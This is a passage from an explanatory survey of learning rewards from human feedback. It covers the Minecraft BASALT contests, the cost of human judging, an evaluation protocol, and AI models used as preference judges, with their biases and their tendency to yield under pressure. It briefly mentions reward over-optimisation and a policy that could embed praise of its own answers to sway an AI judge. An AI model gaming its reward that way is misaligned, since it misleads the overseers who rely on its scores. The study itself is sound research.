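By the formula above, people would beat the winning agent about 87% of the time. The winning agent would beat the version with random movement only about 58% of the time, and their ratings differ by less than the uncertainty of either rating. Most of the improvement over imitation therefore came from the hand-written parts and the image labels.

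KAIROS won almost entirely because of the waterfall task. Second-placed obsidian used only imitation, and NotYourRL came third after dropping its reward model. None of the top teams used live human feedback. The top three scores (0.67, 0.61 and 0.55) were so close that, according to Shah and colleagues, a second round of judging might have changed the order.

Programming by hand won again in 2022. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report that the winner, GoUp, combined scripts with image detectors and a movement policy trained by imitation. KAIROS changed its approach and learned a reward from people's comparisons, alongside imitation. It came ninth. Another team that worked on preference-based rewards, KABasalt, also finished just below the organisers' simple imitation agent:

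| Who played | Average score, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | 0.73 |
| Simple imitation agent | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

This is weak evidence against learned rewards, because time and feedback were tightly limited and KABasalt was still struggling to make its software work with a large pretrained model. But learned rewards gave no visible advantage over copying people on tasks designed for learning from people.

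### What the judging cost

The organisers had expected to spend about $100 on judging each entry. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2022 they spent $14,849 on 3,049 usable comparisons. That is about $4.87 per comparison and $870 for each of the 17 agents and human players ranked. The 65 raters needed 273 hours. They had to pass a Minecraft quiz and explain every choice in writing, and the organisers discarded 417 poor answers. The same money would have bought about two million labels at the price Christiano and colleagues estimated for short Atari clips.

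Judging can also be slow and uninformative. In 2021, raters declared a draw in 80% of comparisons. This fell to between 28% and 44% in 2022, when the agents were better but the raters also came from a different platform. A public leaderboard was meant to guide teams during the 2021 contest, but it had too few comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

Researchers rarely tune settings by human judgement because the comparisons are expensive. If a new setting wins 60% of decided comparisons against the old one, a researcher needs about 194 of them for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At $4.87 each, they cost $945, so testing a dozen such settings costs over $11,000. If the new setting wins 70%, about 47 decided comparisons are enough, and they cost $229.

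### What became of the benchmark

In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues turned the contest into a permanent benchmark with nearly 14,000 recordings of human play and all the 2022 comparisons, so that researchers can rank a new agent against the old ones without paying for everything again. The raters had also answered specific questions, and their answers revealed differences that a success rate would not show. For example, GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did, but chose worse locations and took worse pictures. The benchmark's rules allow automatic judging during development but require human judges for final results.

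Later work has moved towards automatic judging and success rates. *MineStudio* (2024), a software toolkit for Minecraft agents, uses AI models that understand images and text to analyse the videos. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), Ryu, Chen and colleagues report the share of attempts that succeed. Their agent learned from videos of people playing and from its own practice, with no reward function and no record of which keys the players pressed. It found a cave in 82% of attempts (people managed 95%) and made a waterfall in 36% (people managed 100%). No learned agent in their comparison completed the pen or the house, although GoUp's scripts built a house in 91% of attempts. Success rates are easier to compare across papers than ratings, but they don't measure which of two successful waterfalls is more beautiful, and beauty was part of the original task.

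### A minimum protocol for a real task

1. Describe the task in words and choose the settings before training, or tune them on a similar task with a known reward, as Shah and colleagues suggest. Report how many settings you tried, since the best of many will look better than a typical one.
2. Test the reward model on new human labels for the current policy's behaviour. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* explains why older or borrowed pairs can mislead. Low accuracy is a reason to stop, but high accuracy isn't enough to continue without other checks, as *RewardBench 2* found.
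3. Look at the policy's highest-scoring behaviour throughout training, and read the reward model's reasons if it gives any. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse.
4. Train one policy on a meaningless reward, the control that Shin and colleagues used, and another by imitation. The 2022 contest shows why imitation is needed too, since it beat two attempts at learning a reward.
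5. Have people compare whole attempts by all the policies from the same starting points, which the policies haven't seen in training. *BEDD* sets this rule for Minecraft. Choose people who didn't provide the training labels, because OpenAI's live test of its flattering update relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training.
6. Check the raters. Milani and colleagues used a quiz, written reasons and specific questions, and they recommend including a random agent, which should do badly on everything except avoiding harm.
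7. Plan for at least 47 decided comparisons per pair of policies to detect a large difference and about 194 to detect a modest one, plus extra for draws. Record new attempts for these comparisons where possible, because 194 verdicts on the same ten videos reveal more about the raters than about the policy.

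## Can AI models answer in people's place?

The 2022 Minecraft contest paid almost $5 for each human comparison, while a language model can compare two short texts for about a cent. An engineer describes the task in words, and the model, called an AI judge, uses the description to pick the better of two behaviours. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls training on these choices reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

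*RL-VLM-F* (2024) applies the idea to images. The engineer only has to write a goal. Software then picks two images from the policy's recordings and prompts a vision-language model to choose the one that better matches the goal. The model writes out its answer, and a second prompt turns that text into a label. If the model gives no preference, the software discards the pair.

An AI judge can label real tasks because, unlike the simulated teachers in B-Pref, it doesn't need a true reward. Researchers can use one in place of people to compare training methods, and it should then make the same kinds of mistakes as people. But if developers use one to replace people in training a finished product, it should make as few mistakes as possible.

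### Comparing methods without people

In the best-known test of AI judges as stand-ins for people, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined several OpenAI models with different prompts to create 13 judges. During training, it reversed 25% of the judges' labels to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand labels from the judges cost $6 to $12, compared with $300 from crowdworkers. Before the reversals, the judges agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

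The researchers then ran the same methods with AI labels and AI evaluation, and again with human labels and human evaluation. The table shows how often each system's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model:

| Method | AI labels and evaluation | Human labels and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Picking the best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
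| Imitating answers picked by the reward model | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 examples, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 examples, no preferences | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differed only in the order of the two systems trained without preferences, so their rank correlation is 0.94. The paper's headline figure of 0.98 also counts existing models such as GPT-4, which are easier to rank because their quality varies so much. The agreement is better than in Uni-RLHF, where the combination that did best with simulated labels came fifth with crowd labels. But the comparison covers only simple requests, one small starting model and 16 crowdworkers, whom the researchers had selected for agreeing with them.

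The result also depended on making the judges inconsistent. A single GPT-4 judge agreed with people slightly more often than the group of 13 did, but its labels made picking the best of 1,024 answers look much better than reinforcement learning, when it was actually worse. This happened because answers never got worse with GPT-4's labels as training pushed the reward model's score higher, whereas with human labels they improved for a while and then got worse. GPT-4's labels varied far less than people's, and Dubois and colleagues think human variability partly causes over-optimisation.

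Even the noisy judges did not reliably show which training settings would work with human labels. For example, the penalty for moving away from the original model had to be set differently for human labels. A researcher could therefore use AlpacaFarm to choose a method but would have to tune it again with people.

Later work showed that high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can reverse the ranking of models that are better than itself. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so X scores 95 and Y, the better model, scores 85.

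A judge that grades 85% of a model's answers correctly can overestimate or underestimate the model's score by up to 15 points. In the worst case, two models must score more than 30 points apart for the judge to rank them reliably. Real errors are usually less extreme, but when Dorner and colleagues used a model with 79% accuracy to rank ten leading models on a knowledge test, the order changed considerably.

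### Training on AI labels

AlpacaFarm also tested AI labels as a replacement for human ones. People compared the finished policies with the same older OpenAI model:

| Labels used for reinforcement learning | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 AI judges with reversed labels | 43% |
| One GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The AI judges that best imitated human inconsistency produced the worst policy. GPT-4's more consistent labels provided about half the improvement that human labels did, at a small fraction of the price.

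AI models have improved greatly since 2023, but their agreement with experts can still be low. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the legal documents that their 51 lawyers had judged. On each task, they ranked the three levels of quality by GPT-5.4's choices and by the lawyers' pooled choices. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.375. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.611, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better substitute. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 picked the document intended to be better 69 and 67 times out of 100, about as often as an individual lawyer. A model can therefore be as good as one expert and still be a poor replacement for the combined judgement of many.

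Results on robot video are weaker. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) used a model that scores how well each image matches a phrase such as "open the door". To compare two clips, it added up the scores for each and labelled the one with the higher total as preferred. On five simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained only on these labels had no meaningful success. The scores were too coarse for precise movements, and even in a perfect demonstration they didn't rise steadily as the robot made progress.

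Models that can describe and compare images may do better, but *DAPPER* (2025), a study of robot skills, warns that they are often overconfident when choosing between clips. The small model of this kind that Li and colleagues tested got nearly half of its labels wrong.

Changing the loss can limit the damage from wrong labels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes replacing the usual logarithmic loss with the absolute error, which earlier work found better suited to noisy labels. If the reward model gives the recorded answer a probability of 2%, the usual loss is 3.9 and the absolute error is 0.98. At 50%, the losses are 0.69 and 0.5. The loss for a surprising label is almost six times the loss for an uncertain one under the usual loss, but about twice under the absolute error. The absolute error helps when surprising labels are mostly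 mistakes, but it also makes the reward model slower to learn from surprising labels that are correct.

### How steady are AI judges?

An AI judge may give a different answer when asked the same question again, even though it doesn't get tired. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. Verdicts on most pairs were much steadier than this, but on 28% of pairs, more than a fifth differed. All the pairs were hard to judge, because Yagubyan chose ones in which both answers were good.

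Minimizing the randomness in the models' output lowered the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict also helps. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 about 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. But extra votes only give a more precise measure of what the judge tends to prefer, which may not be what people prefer.

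Consistent biases are a bigger problem than random changes. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. One judge favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 pairs, although this may be partly because the judge's own model had written those answers. Dubois and colleagues found that their judges favoured both the first answer and answers from their own model. Randomising the order turns the bias towards the first answer into noise, but doesn't remove a judge's bias towards its own model's answers.

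Wu tested whether AI judges stand by their choices. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of chatbot answers and were then told, calmly but falsely, that they had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models seem to do far better than the human participants, who rarely noticed swaps, but the models could still see their original responses. When the original response gave a choice without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 52%.

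The models were much less steady under mild social pressure. Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, then said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid results, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. People didn't take this test, so it doesn't show that they would have resisted better.

In ordinary labelling nobody argues with the judge, so these figures don't measure how many labels would be wrong. The weakness matters more if the judge's instructions hint at the answer the engineer expects. It could also matter if the policy learns to put praise for its answers in the answers themselves, since the judge reads them.

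### Who checks the judge?

The main objection to AI judges is that someone has to check them against people on the task at hand, which brings back the human work they were supposed to remove. The usual reply is that a small sample of human answers is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this and finds that AI judges can "sometimes replace humans". The test requires the same people to label every item, which large projects rarely manage.

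*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much agreement changes. By default, agreement may fall by at most 10% of the human disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the judge included must stay above 0.56. The software repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the judge passes if it stays within the limit in about 95% of them.

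The study tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 35% of the 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt. Success depended more on the task than on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no judge passed on persuasion or loneliness. On MultiPref's comparisons of chatbot answers, agreement among people was 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while replacing one with the small Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12.

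About 100 items were often enough, which supports the reply. With three human labels per item, that is 300 answers. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study typically took about two minutes per comparison, so even experts would need only about ten hours. That is little work for a project that would otherwise need thousands of labels.

But a judge can pass the test and still give bad labels. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and human agreement was only 0.04 for preferences between generated videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with people, such as preferring long answers. And a judge can match people overall but not a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations,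 four models passed, but three failed when the researchers compared them only with Latinx annotators.

In reward learning, a single check against human answers also isn't enough, because the policy keeps changing. Ghosh and colleagues adapted their vision-language model to the task with labels collected early in training. In one version, the policy's success rate rose at first and then fell, because the model had learned from clips of a weak policy and couldn't judge a better one. Training the model to predict which action connects two successive images prevented the decline. A project without such a fix would have to collect a new sample of human answers whenever the policy's behaviour changed noticeably.

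A small sample saves less when the aim is to measure a policy's quality precisely. Suppose a judge prefers a new policy to the old one in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. People also answer 200 comparisons, on which the judge prefers the new policy 68% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. Subtracting the difference of 8 points gives a corrected estimate of 62%. The correction removes the judge's average bias, but its precision depends on the 200 human answers. With unlimited AI labels and the best possible weighting, each human answer is worth

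$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

ordinary ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 human answers worth 133, and making them worth 1,000 takes a correlation of about 0.95. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the factor can't exceed 2. In that case, the 194 human comparisons needed to detect a modest improvement could fall to 97 at best. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when a strong model judged much weaker ones.

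### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A project can also divide the labelling between an AI judge and people. In the method of Ghosh and colleagues, the vision-language model labels every pair, and the software checks each label against the reward model's own prediction. If the reward model gives the label a probability of $p$, the mismatch is $-\ln p$. Suppose the software accepts labels with a mismatch below 0.5 and reverses those above 2.5. (The real limits change during training.)

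| Probability of the judge's label | Mismatch | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | The software keeps the label |
| 40% | 0.92 | A person may label the pair |
| 5% | 3.00 | The software reverses the label |

People label randomly selected pairs from the middle group, up to 5% of each batch. Their labels train the reward model and adapt the vision-language model to the task.

With 1,000 human labels, this method matched the success rate that PEBBLE, a widely used preference method, reached with 2,000. It needed only 500 when the vision-language model had already adapted to a related task, such as closing a window before learning to open one. A version that sent people random pairs instead of uncertain ones also beat PEBBLE with the same number of human labels but did worse than the full method, so part of the saving came from the AI labels and part from choosing which pairs people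 saw. However, the robot was simulated, and the description of the experiments mentions no recruited labellers, so the "human" answers may have come from a program.

When the software filtered the AI labels without any human answers, the policy hardly improved, because the reward model had learned from the same bad labels it was supposed to catch. The full method, which includes human answers, could have a milder form of this problem. If the vision-language model always mistakes a gripper near a handle for one holding it, the reward model may learn the same mistake. The two would then agree, so no person would see those pairs.

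A project could guard against this by also sending people a small random sample of the pairs whose labels the software classified as reliable. If 10% of those labels were wrong, a sample of 50 would include at least one wrong label 99.5% of the time.
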